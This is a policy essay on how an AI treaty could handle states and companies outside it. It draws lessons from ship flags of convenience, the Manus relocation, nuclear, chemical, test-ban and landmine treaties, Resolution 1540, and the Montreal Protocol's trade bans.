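The Marshall Islands government gets a surprisingly small share of the money from its ship registry, roughly $8 million a year, or less than three cents per tonne of carrying capacity. Shipowners can easily change flags, which keeps the price down. This income is still about 3% of the country's GDP, enough that a government would defend it. If many states could host a banned AI project, competition among them would probably keep the price down too.

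Other countries responded by inspecting ships in port. In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany and spilled its whole cargo of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships systematically, and authorities in Asia and elsewhere made similar agreements. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and can ban one that keeps failing. The Paris group also publishes white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often their ships fail, and inspects ships under poorly performing flags more often.

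The main shipping conventions, including the one on safety, require parties to give the ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own. A state therefore can't help shipowners escape the safety rules by staying outside the convention, because their ships still have to enter the parties' ports.

The pressure worked on the big registries because they had customers to lose. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have both earned places on the white list. Panama's drop to the grey list in 2023 shows that even large registries can be downgraded. Inspection has much less effect on ships that never call at a strict port. Since 2022, old tankers carrying Russian oil to Asia have moved to flags such as Gabon's and Cameroon's, and some sail under fake registrations.

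### Offshore AI

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, predicted that AI would move offshore as ships and money have. He imagined a firm that wants to sell election disinformation its own country bans. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from Ireland, runs it in a rented Brazilian data centre on data from a country with weak privacy law, and sends the profits to Guernsey. Each step might be legal where it happens. Nussbaum thought that if owners can escape regulation with ships, which are large and easy to track, software should be even harder to control. He expected models to get smaller and cheaper, and to spread to people with less to lose than the big companies.

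Three and a half years later, models have spread much as he expected, but no frontier developer has moved to a small state to escape safety rules. In March 2026, United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warned only that developers "might" move, and named none that had. One reason is that developers have had few rules to escape, as no country limits how capable a model may be.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold find in *AI regulation* that companies seldom move abroad to avoid a regulation, even when their product is digital, because governments can apply their laws beyond their borders. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever the server is. Companies with large physical assets are easier to regulate than those without, and frontier AI needs very large data centres.

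Lancieri and colleagues also describe how a country becomes a haven. When a company gains by moving there, the country receives some of the gain through jobs, exports and taxes, which gives it a reason to keep its rules loose while other countries bear the harm. Their example is Ireland, which is neither poor nor weak. They also note that Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more permissive, and then offered the results to readers in Europe. An AI developer could similarly train a model where training is legal and sell it everywhere else.

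So far, governments have mostly attracted AI companies with electricity, capital and stability rather than lax safety rules. The United Arab Emirates is building a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners, including OpenAI. Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed AI company, Humain, in 2025. Both countries depend on American chips, which require licences from Washington. Singaporean minister Chee Hong Tat said in July 2026 that his country offers companies a stable base and does not focus on their origin or industry (China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

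He was answering questions about Manus, the clearest case yet of an AI company that tried to change countries. Manus makes an agent that uses Western companies' models for tasks such as coding and market research. In July 2025 it closed its offices in China, moved to Singapore and re-incorporated its parent company there. The move got round both American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). In December Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more.

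On 27 April 2026, China's top planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus in a one-sentence statement. It did so even though most of Manus's staff were by then in Singapore, according to Meta, which insisted that the deal was lawful (Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). Lim (2026) reports in *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* that Beijing feared other promising companies would follow and take their technology and talent to the United States. By September, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026).

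Singapore did not defend Manus, which had recently moved there. Chee said that China had broken no local law and that a company's home government decides whether it may leave. If a rich and well-run state takes that view, a poor one is unlikely to stand up to Beijing. However, China only stopped a sale. Manus had already left and kept operating.

### Whether an American frontier company could leave

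Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US government could easily stop a frontier company from moving abroad, and probably would. To escape American control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights, because the government would still have leverage over it if it rented from American cloud providers.

The president could first block the chips from leaving, because export controls cover moving a controlled chip out of the country even if nobody sells it. He could then use emergency powers to freeze assets and forbid transactions with a foreign interest, which would cover the company's funds and probably its weights. Neither step needs a vote in Congress, and breaking the rules is a crime.

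The company could not leave unnoticed. Smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer has millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would also have to know the plan. Banks, cloud providers and shipping firms that helped would also face penalties.

The remaining option is to abandon everything and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks the company would then lose its place at the frontier. Most of its computing power is in the United States, foreign chipmakers depend on American equipment that the US government could withhold, and every major bank wants to keep doing business in America. What the staff remember would probably not be enough. Redwood Research also expects politicians in both parties to support blocking the move, even if the company were only going to Canada or Europe.

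The government has since shown that it can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic switched the models off the same day, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department withdrew the order at the end of the month, after the company added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*). A government that can do this could also stop a company from shipping its weights abroad, although this order did not concern relocation.

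The argument is convincing for a whole company leaving at once, but weaker for a gradual move. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, agrees that no ally could take over Anthropic outright. One Amazon project was to give the company about a million chips, while all of Europe's public supercomputers together had around 57,000. But he thinks allied democracies could attract a sizeable minority of American developers' computing power and business through contracts, tax terms and faster permits, provided they did it quietly and with Washington's consent. Britain has tried something like this by proposing a bigger Anthropic office in London and a second stock market listing there, according to PYMNTS. Redwood Research expects a backlash against slow departures too, but each step would look like ordinary expansion, and Washington has itself approved large data centres in the Gulf.

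New companies are a bigger gap. Redwood Research accepts that individuals can leave with their own money, but relies on their being unable to keep up with the companies they left. Under a treaty, those companies would have stopped, so a group of researchers who moved abroad would only have to keep working until they reached something dangerous, which would take less computing power each year. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* adds that as AI systems do more of the work, companies will depend less on where skilled people want to live. This route to dangerous AI would be slow, but it is the one most open to a small host state.

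How easily a company can leave also depends on its home state. The United States can cut a company off from chips and dollars, and China can put pressure on founders whose families and assets are still there. France or Canada would have less leverage over a departing company and would need American help. The US president may also choose not to use the powers Redwood Research describes. If the United States were outside the treaty, its companies would have no reason to leave.

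### Paying states to join

If small states are cheap for a company to persuade, the treaty's parties can afford to persuade them too. Paying $10 million a year to each of the roughly 150 countries that had no public cloud region in 2024 would cost $1.5 billion a year, about 0.2% of what the five American cloud companies were expected to spend in 2026. But the parties would have to keep all 150 satisfied, because a developer needs only one. A developer that expected enormous profits could offer a single government a hundred times what the parties were paying it. Governments might also talk to developers just to get more money from the parties.

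The parties can offer more than money. Under a treaty in force since 2024, Australia promises to help defend Tuvalu, which is losing land to the sea, and lets up to 280 Tuvaluans a year move to Australia. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before it makes security arrangements with anyone else, and the treaty counts telecommunications and energy infrastructure as security. Australia might therefore be able to veto a deal between Tuvalu and a foreign AI developer backed by another government, however much the developer would pay. Similarly, the Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment to win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024.

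Small governments also have goals beyond getting the best offer. The Marshall Islands earns money from its ship registry, yet in 2021 it joined the Solomon Islands in proposing a tax of $100 on every tonne of carbon dioxide that ships emit, because rising seas threaten it more than losing registry business would. Many small states want affordable access to AI, help in using it and some say over rules that others are writing. If a treaty offered these, its members would have less need to pay small states to cooperate, and those states' governments would find it harder to justify accepting a rival offer to their own citizens.

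Offers like these can work on governments that want money, protection or a say in decisions. A government that wants the technology for its own defence is much harder to persuade, because the offer has to be worth more to it than the technology.

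## What states outside arms control treaties have done

Arms control treaties have had outsiders for more than half a century, and some have worked much better than others despite them. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted nuclear weapons for their own defence and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

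| Treaty | Parties | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191, counting North Korea | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan; North Korea considers itself out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Not in force | Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia |
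| Mine Ban Treaty | 162 | 35 states, including the United States, China, Russia and India |

The figure of 191 parties comes from *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It includes North Korea because the parties have never formally settled whether its withdrawal was valid. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has no nuclear programme and has probably never got round to joining.

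### The nuclear holdouts

The NPT lets only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its civil nuclear material. Because of the cut-off date, India, Israel and Pakistan could join only by disarming. They might have liked recognition as nuclear powers, but the parties would have had to amend the treaty to offer it.

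Israel probably had its first nuclear weapons by the late 1960s and has never confirmed having them. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied after India promised to use it peacefully. Pakistan began its own programme after losing a war to India in 1971, and both countries carried out a series of nuclear tests in May 1998. At the start of 2025, these three states and North Korea had about 490 warheads between them, or 4% of the world's total, and the five recognised nuclear powers had the rest.

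States outside the treaties did more harm by giving their rivals a reason to arm. China's first nuclear test in 1964 alarmed India, and India's programme then led Pakistan to pursue its own. But suppliers of nuclear technology made it harder to stay outside. After India's 1974 test, Canada suspended its nuclear supply agreements, and seven supplier countries formed a group, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to agree on what they would export and on what conditions. From 1992, the group's members sold reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities. By 2008, many of India's power reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium.

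Withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is legally easy. A party must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave one day's notice in January 2003, arguing that it had already served the rest of the three months in 1993, when it announced a withdrawal and suspended it just before it took effect. No other country has used the withdrawal clause, but Iran may. It stopped cooperating with IAEA inspectors after Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites, and in November 2026 a senior member of its parliament offered to pass an exit law quickly if the leadership wanted one. The foreign ministry replied that Iran had made no such decision and would keep its obligations while it was a member, according to Профиль's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*, a Russian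 news report.

### The exemption for India

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. The group's 45 members adopted the American proposal by consensus, according to the *NSG Public Statement* (2008). Pacific Forum and other critics noted that members could now sell India nuclear material and technology for civil facilities under IAEA inspection, although India kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT.

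In return, India agreed to separate its civil and military facilities, open the civil ones to inspectors, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and bring its export rules into line with those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the separation plan, eight of its 22 power reactors would stay closed to inspectors, and imported fuel for the other 14 would leave more of India's own uranium for weapons. India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, welcomed the group's decision as the end of his country's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" (Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

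Critics objected that the exemption rewarded India for staying out. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa had given up the right to nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civil nuclear technology, whereas India now had both the weapons and the access. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, argues that Washington forced the exemption through to gain closer strategic relations with India, and that other suppliers went along because they wanted to sell there. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had openly opposed the deal.

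The Carnegie Endowment (2011), a Washington think tank, proposed fourteen conditions that any country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would have to meet to become a full member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so that India would not be the only outsider with a way to join. India and Pakistan both applied in May 2016, but the group has not settled the matter, and China has opposed admitting India while it remains outside the NPT.

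No party has left the NPT to seek the same terms in the 18 years since India was exempted from restrictions on nuclear trade, which suggests that the exemption did not make staying out attractive. India's route would be hard to copy, because it took 34 years of restricted trade, a market of more than a billion people and an American president who wanted a partner against China. A small state that stayed out could expect to face the restrictions and not be exempted.

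The exemption did have drawbacks, however. China later built four more power reactors in Pakistan, despite objections that the suppliers' rules forbade them. Pakistan cited India's special treatment when it blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. Pakistan, India's rival, therefore responded much as the critics had feared, though it was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

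### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. More than 30 countries explored the option at some point, according to *Durable institution under fire*, a study of how the NPT might cope with a world of several competing great powers. Ten of them built weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own, and roughly two-thirds stopped before they had any.

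These thirty or so countries are a better test of the treaty than its 191 members, most of which could not have built a bomb or never wanted to. But they do not show how much of the restraint was due to the treaty. The main rival explanation, which the Washington Free Beacon favours, is American alliances. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build nuclear weapons but relied on American protection instead. South Korea and Taiwan both had secret programmes in the 1970s and abandoned them when the United States threatened to withdraw its support. Taiwan had pursued its programme despite ratifying the treaty in 1970.

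Alliances can't explain every case. Sweden gave up its nuclear plans in the 1960s although it belonged to no alliance. South Africa had no American guarantee when it took its six bombs apart, and Egypt has stayed in the treaty although it borders a nuclear-armed Israel. *Durable institution under fire* also cites statistical work in which Fuhrmann and Lupu found that treaty membership affects how states behave, even after accounting for the fact that willing states are more likely to join.

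The two explanations also overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union promoted the treaty together to preserve their military advantage, keep influence over their allies and avoid being drawn into smaller states' nuclear wars. They pressed their own allies to join. American pressure might have ended South Korea's programme without a treaty, but inspections made it easier for the country's neighbours to believe that it had ended. *Durable institution under fire* warns that this arrangement may not outlast the conditions that produced it, because enforcing the rules now requires agreement among more powers with less in common.

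### The Khan network

Pakistan's programme damaged the NPT most through one of its scientists, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and took uranium enrichment designs home. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of companies and middlemen in several countries. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts to Libya, and the network collapsed soon afterwards.

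Pakistan broke no treaty obligation, because it had none. Its president pardoned Khan in 2004 and refused to let foreign investigators question him. But much of the network's work took place in countries that had already joined the NPT. A company in Malaysia, a party since 1970, made the parts found on the intercepted ship, and a company in South Africa, a party since 1991, built equipment for the Libyan plant. The network also traded through Dubai in the United Arab Emirates, a party since 1995. Two of its customers, Iran and Libya, were also parties.

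Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, traces this partly to the treaty's wording. The NPT allows parties to export equipment for making nuclear material only if the material will be under inspection, but it does not specify which equipment this covers. The suppliers' group wrote detailed lists, but these are not legally binding, and countries outside the group had no duty to follow them. Malaysia was outside the group and had no comprehensive law on such exports until 2010. The Malaysian police concluded that the company had not known what the parts were for.

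South Africa, by contrast, belonged to the suppliers' group and had an export law, but its authorities did not detect the work until the network was already falling apart. They then prosecuted several people involved, two of whom pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences. Blackford points out that governments with weaker intelligence services may not learn enough to stop an export.

Nearly every state had joined the NPT, but its coverage had large gaps. An inspector could visit a declared reactor in Malaysia, but nobody was responsible for checking an engineering workshop.

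Export controls still had some effect. Blackford notes that established suppliers had not sold anyone a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. If Iran and Libya could have bought from those suppliers, they might not have needed Khan. Libya paid tens of millions of dollars for a plant that never worked and gave up its programme in December 2003. Iran got further because it learned to make the equipment itself. Blackford judges that most of the problems were at the margins of the system, among new suppliers and careless members, and that these were enough to put the whole system at risk.

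Daniel Salisbury, a researcher at King's College London, has studied the "third countries" that such networks use, where the goods neither originate nor end up. Malaysia is his main case. Besides Khan's network, buyers working for Iran moved goods through companies in Kuala Lumpur, and a North Korean front company sold military radios from there. A country like this attracts smugglers for some of the same reasons it attracts honest businesses, such as good ports, capable manufacturers and easy company registration. The radio business came to light in 2017, seven years after Malaysia passed its export law, so the law alone did not solve the problem.

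### Binding every state without a treaty

In April 2004, a few months after the network's exposure, the UN Security Council tried to close such gaps with Resolution 1540. It requires all UN members to pass and enforce laws that bar private individuals and groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the export of related materials. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind every member, so no government had to sign or ratify it, and it applied to India and Israel on the same day as Malaysia. Pakistan, which had a temporary seat on the Council, voted in favour.

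By mid-2025, 185 states had submitted the report on their laws and controls that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires, and only eight had not (Kazmi, 2025, *Strengthening UNSCR 1540*). That is wider participation than most treaties achieve, but each report is only a government's own account of what it has done, and Kazmi concedes that the reports vary in depth and quality. Some states lack the staff to put the obligations into working law. In 2024 and 2025, 24 of them made 33 formal requests for help, through a process that often leaves them unsure which donor is responding.

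The committee that oversees the resolution also has problems. Its members failed to agree on a work programme for 2025, and posts in its group of experts were vacant. They have not revised their checklist for assessing countries since 2017, and Kazmi finds that it does not fully cover AI, synthetic biology or cloud computing. But the Council has extended the committee's mandate until 2032, so it has time to fix these problems.

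Kazmi, who advises Pakistan's nuclear command, praises the resolution for applying to everyone equally. Pakistan is outside the NPT, so he has an obvious reason to like a rule that doesn't restrict its weapons. The resolution restricts private actors, so it would cover another Khan working for profit but not a government building a bomb. This made it acceptable to the holdouts. India and Pakistan would have found a resolution telling them to disarm much harder to accept, and the Security Council's permanent members could also veto any rule that restricted them.

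### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts pressure on states outside it by restricting their trade in chemicals. From the day it took effect, in April 1997, parties could trade the most dangerous chemicals only with other parties. Three years later the restriction extended to a second group, which includes some chemicals with industrial uses. Buyers outside the convention can still get a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, but they have to certify how they will use the chemicals.

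These rules probably helped persuade the United States to join. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed outside, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. The Clinton administration also had strong military and diplomatic reasons to join, but the trade limits gave a powerful industry a reason to lobby for a treaty that would subject it to inspections.

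North Korea has much less trade to lose. South Korea estimates that the North has 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and in 2017 North Korean agents had Kim Jong Un's half-brother killed with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but never ratified it, and Egypt refuses to join while Israel stays outside a different treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Even so, by July 2023 the convention's parties had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

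Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its forces fired rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, into suburbs of Damascus in August 2013, killing hundreds of people. It joined within weeks, under threat of American air strikes and pressure from its ally Russia. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and precursors, and an international mission had shipped all of that abroad by June 2014.

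However, Syria had not declared everything. Investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in further attacks, including one on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017 that killed around 90 people. In 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights. Joining still made a difference, because the 1,300 tonnes it had declared could have killed many more people, and inspectors gained a legal right to ask about the rest. But Syria's government had accepted the treaty to escape an attack, so joining was a weak sign that it meant to comply.

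### The test ban and the price of unanimity

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and has not taken effect. Its minimum participation clause requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, pointing out that the United States had never ratified.

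India objected to the clause from the start, because it had already announced that it would not sign and saw its inclusion on the list as an attempt to coerce it. The clause gave every state on the list, including India, a veto.

Other treaties have used easier entry rules, including the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time from opening to taking effect | Important states missing at the start |
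|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain, plus any 40 others | 20 months | France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | 4 years and 3 months | Russia, which ratified later that year |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Any 40 | 15 months | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 | 3 years and 4 months | All nine nuclear-armed states |
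| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Not applicable |

The NPT also named states that had to ratify it before it could take effect, but it named only three, and those three had led the effort to write it. The prohibition treaty took effect 90 days after its fiftieth ratification, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, and so far binds no state that has nuclear weapons.

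If a treaty's minimum participation clause sets the threshold too low, the treaty takes effect without the states that matter, and its parties give something up while their rivals do not. A higher threshold reduces that risk, but if it is too high, a single state can block the treaty or, as Russia did with Kyoto, demand concessions in return for ratifying it.

Suppose each of the 44 named states is 95% likely to ratify, independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify is 0.95^44, or about 10%. With three named states, it is 86%. If the clause had required any 40 of the 44, the chance would have been about 93%, but the four missing states could have been the four with the most active test programmes. Real states also don't decide independently. Pakistan is unlikely to ratify before India, and China has been waiting for the United States, so even 10% may be too high.

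The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, allowed willing countries to start without giving up the goal of full membership. It was to take effect only after every country in the region and several outside powers had ratified it, but each country could waive that condition for itself. Most did, and the treaty began to operate among them in 1969, while Argentina, Brazil and Chile held back until 1994.

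The test ban has done some good even without taking effect. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996. From when the treaty opened for signature to the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly conducted any. The treaty's organisation runs a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six North Korean tests, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. The treaty explains only part of the decline in testing, because the nuclear powers had their own reasons to stop, including large stores of data from earlier tests.

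### Landmines and the exits of 2025

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids parties to use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines. The world's largest military powers never joined. According to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, the 35 states outside the treaty include China, India, Israel, Russia, Syria and the United States.

For a long time, the absence of some states from the Mine Ban Treaty did surprisingly little harm. *Landmine Monitor 2025* counted 94 parties that had finished destroying their stockpiles, which had held more than 55 million mines. It listed 12 non-parties as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing mines. Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* argues that the treaty created a new standard of acceptable behaviour that also changed how non-parties, including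 the United States, acted.

The evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty has influenced the United States, which has not joined it, is mixed. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty can't have caused that decision. In late 2024 the United States announced two shipments of mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty that had promised never to acquire or use them. Any influence the treaty had on US policy was not enough to prevent this during a major war.

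Five countries, all bordering Russia, have left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to РБК's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам*. This is the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Explaining his decision, Finland's president wrote that his country has a long border with Russia, "which is not a party to the Ottawa Agreement", another name for the treaty (Stubb, *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb on withdrawal*). The defence ministers of the other four gave similar reasons and said they wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their forces (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian,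 Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*).

Russia had been outside the treaty for all of its 28 years, and most of these countries knew that when they joined. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and used mines there on a huge scale. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty. An outsider's behaviour and how exposed each party feels seem to matter more than the outsider's absence from the treaty.

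The exits may undo much of what the treaty achieved. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines. That equals about 27% of all the mines that parties have destroyed. Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine is using and making mines, including some that drones drop, and claims to have suspended the treaty. It can't legally leave while it is at war, because its withdrawal would take effect only when the war ends. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years.

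The Mine Ban Treaty is still useful to the countries that remain in it. Mines in Myanmar, the country with the most mine casualties for three years running, do not make cleared fields in Mozambique dangerous again. Lebanon joined in 2026, during a conflict, and no country outside the region bordering Russia has followed the five that withdrew.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like nuclear material, advanced chips are made by only a few countries, which can refuse to sell them. Experience with the chemical convention suggests that trade limits work best on states whose companies have large sales to lose, which describes the Gulf states and Malaysia better than North Korea. The India exemption could be repeated with chips. If the United States one day wanted a large country outside the treaty as an ally, it might ask the other suppliers to sell that country chips anyway, and chip companies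 would be keen to agree.

An AI treaty could also repeat the mistake that Khan exploited. A member country with no law on renting out computing power, or no officials able to enforce one, might host a forbidden project as easily as a non-member. A resolution like 1540 might suit AI better than it suits nuclear weapons, since private companies build most frontier models. But neither the United States nor China could veto it if it were to pass, and the record of the past two decades suggests that many countries would file reports long before they could inspect a data centre.

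Other parts of the nuclear experience do not apply well to AI. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb, whereas the compute needed for a given AI model keeps falling. Seismometers on the other side of the world can detect a nuclear test but not a training run. Most governments also found that they could do without nuclear weapons, which are expensive and earn no money. AI does earn money, so more than four or five countries might want to stay outside a treaty that limited it.

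Diplomats also had time to bring some outsiders into the nuclear treaty, because a government with a bomb still has to decide to use it, and for decades none has. South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs, and inspectors could then check its records against its remaining uranium. A government that joined an AI treaty after building a dangerous model could delete the model, but inspectors could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

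## How ozone, money-laundering and tax rules reach outsiders

Trade limits were a small part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the international rules on ozone, money laundering and corporate tax are designed around making it expensive to stay outside.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, blow insulating foam and clean circuit boards. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a country could stay outside the treaty and still benefit from other countries' cuts. Factories could also move to countries outside the treaty. The economic stakes were large, since American equipment worth more than $128 billion ran on CFCs in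 1987, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

The treaty deals with both problems by restricting trade. The official text, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required parties to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. A further ban covered refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs. The parties also considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics. They dropped the idea in 1993 because their experts found that detecting the traces would cost far more than it was worth.

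A non-party that keeps to the treaty's limits and submits its data can trade as if it were a party. The rule therefore penalises a state for what it does with the chemicals, and membership is only the usual way of showing compliance. Brack, a trade policy researcher, reports that the negotiators later disagreed about the rule's main purpose. Some thought it was to bring countries into the treaty, while others thought it was to stop factories from moving and saw the extra members as a side effect.

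South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the best example of a country that the trade rules brought in. It made 52% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1990, up from 36% a year earlier, and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to substitutes to cost much more than it would receive in aid. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the parties had not yet ruled out a ban on goods made with CFCs.

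Trade limits were not enough to get poorer countries to join. The treaty gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to comply, yet apart from Mexico very few joined before 1990. India and China, with nearly 40% of the world's people, made clear they would join only if somebody helped them pay. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching away from the chemicals. They gave it $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and added $80 million for India and China. By the end of the decade, the total had reached about $1.3 billion.

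That money brought countries into the treaty before it did much to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Between 1986 and 1994 China's use of CFCs and halons, a related group of fire-fighting chemicals, almost doubled, while the European Union's fell by 88%. China was still complying with the treaty, because its first limit did not apply until 1999.

### How a trade ban changes the choice

Scott Barrett modelled the effect of the trade ban in 2016. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides, gives his equations. Each of N countries can either spend Y on cutting pollution or keep the money. When one country spends it, every country, including that one, gets a benefit of bY. No country gains by acting alone, because b is less than 1, but they all gain if they all act, because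 bN is more than 1.

With 12 countries, Y equal to 10 and b equal to 0.2, a country that acts gives up 10 and gets 2 back, so it is 8 worse off whatever the others do. No country acts, although each would have 24 instead of 10 if they all did.

Now suppose the treaty bans trade between parties and non-parties, and that each trading partner a country loses costs it g, here 3. If z other countries have joined, the next country's payoffs are:

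Joining: bY(z + 1) − g(N − z − 1)

Staying out: bYz + Y − gz

| Other countries that have joined | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | −31 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | −16 | 7 |
| 6 | 14 | 22 | −1 | 4 |
| 7 | 16 | 24 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 24 | 32 | 24 | −1 |

Without the ban, staying out is always better by 8. With it, a country prefers to stay out until seven others have joined, and from then on it prefers to join. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the tipping point:

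z = (N − 1)/2 + (1 − b)Y/(2g)

The tipping point in this example is about 6.8. More valuable trade lowers it, but never below half of the other countries. If trade in the example is worth less than about 0.73 per partner, there is no tipping point and the ban achieves nothing. The example leaves out leakage, the extra pollution that appears outside a treaty when production moves there. Barrett's full model includes leakage, and preventing it is another benefit of the ban.

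The free-rider problem has become one of getting the first countries to join. Both "nobody joins" and "everybody joins" are now stable outcomes, and the first few countries to join would do terribly if no others followed. A minimum participation clause removes that risk. If the treaty in the example took effect only after eight countries had ratified it, countries would lose nothing by ratifying early, and once it took effect every remaining country would want to join.

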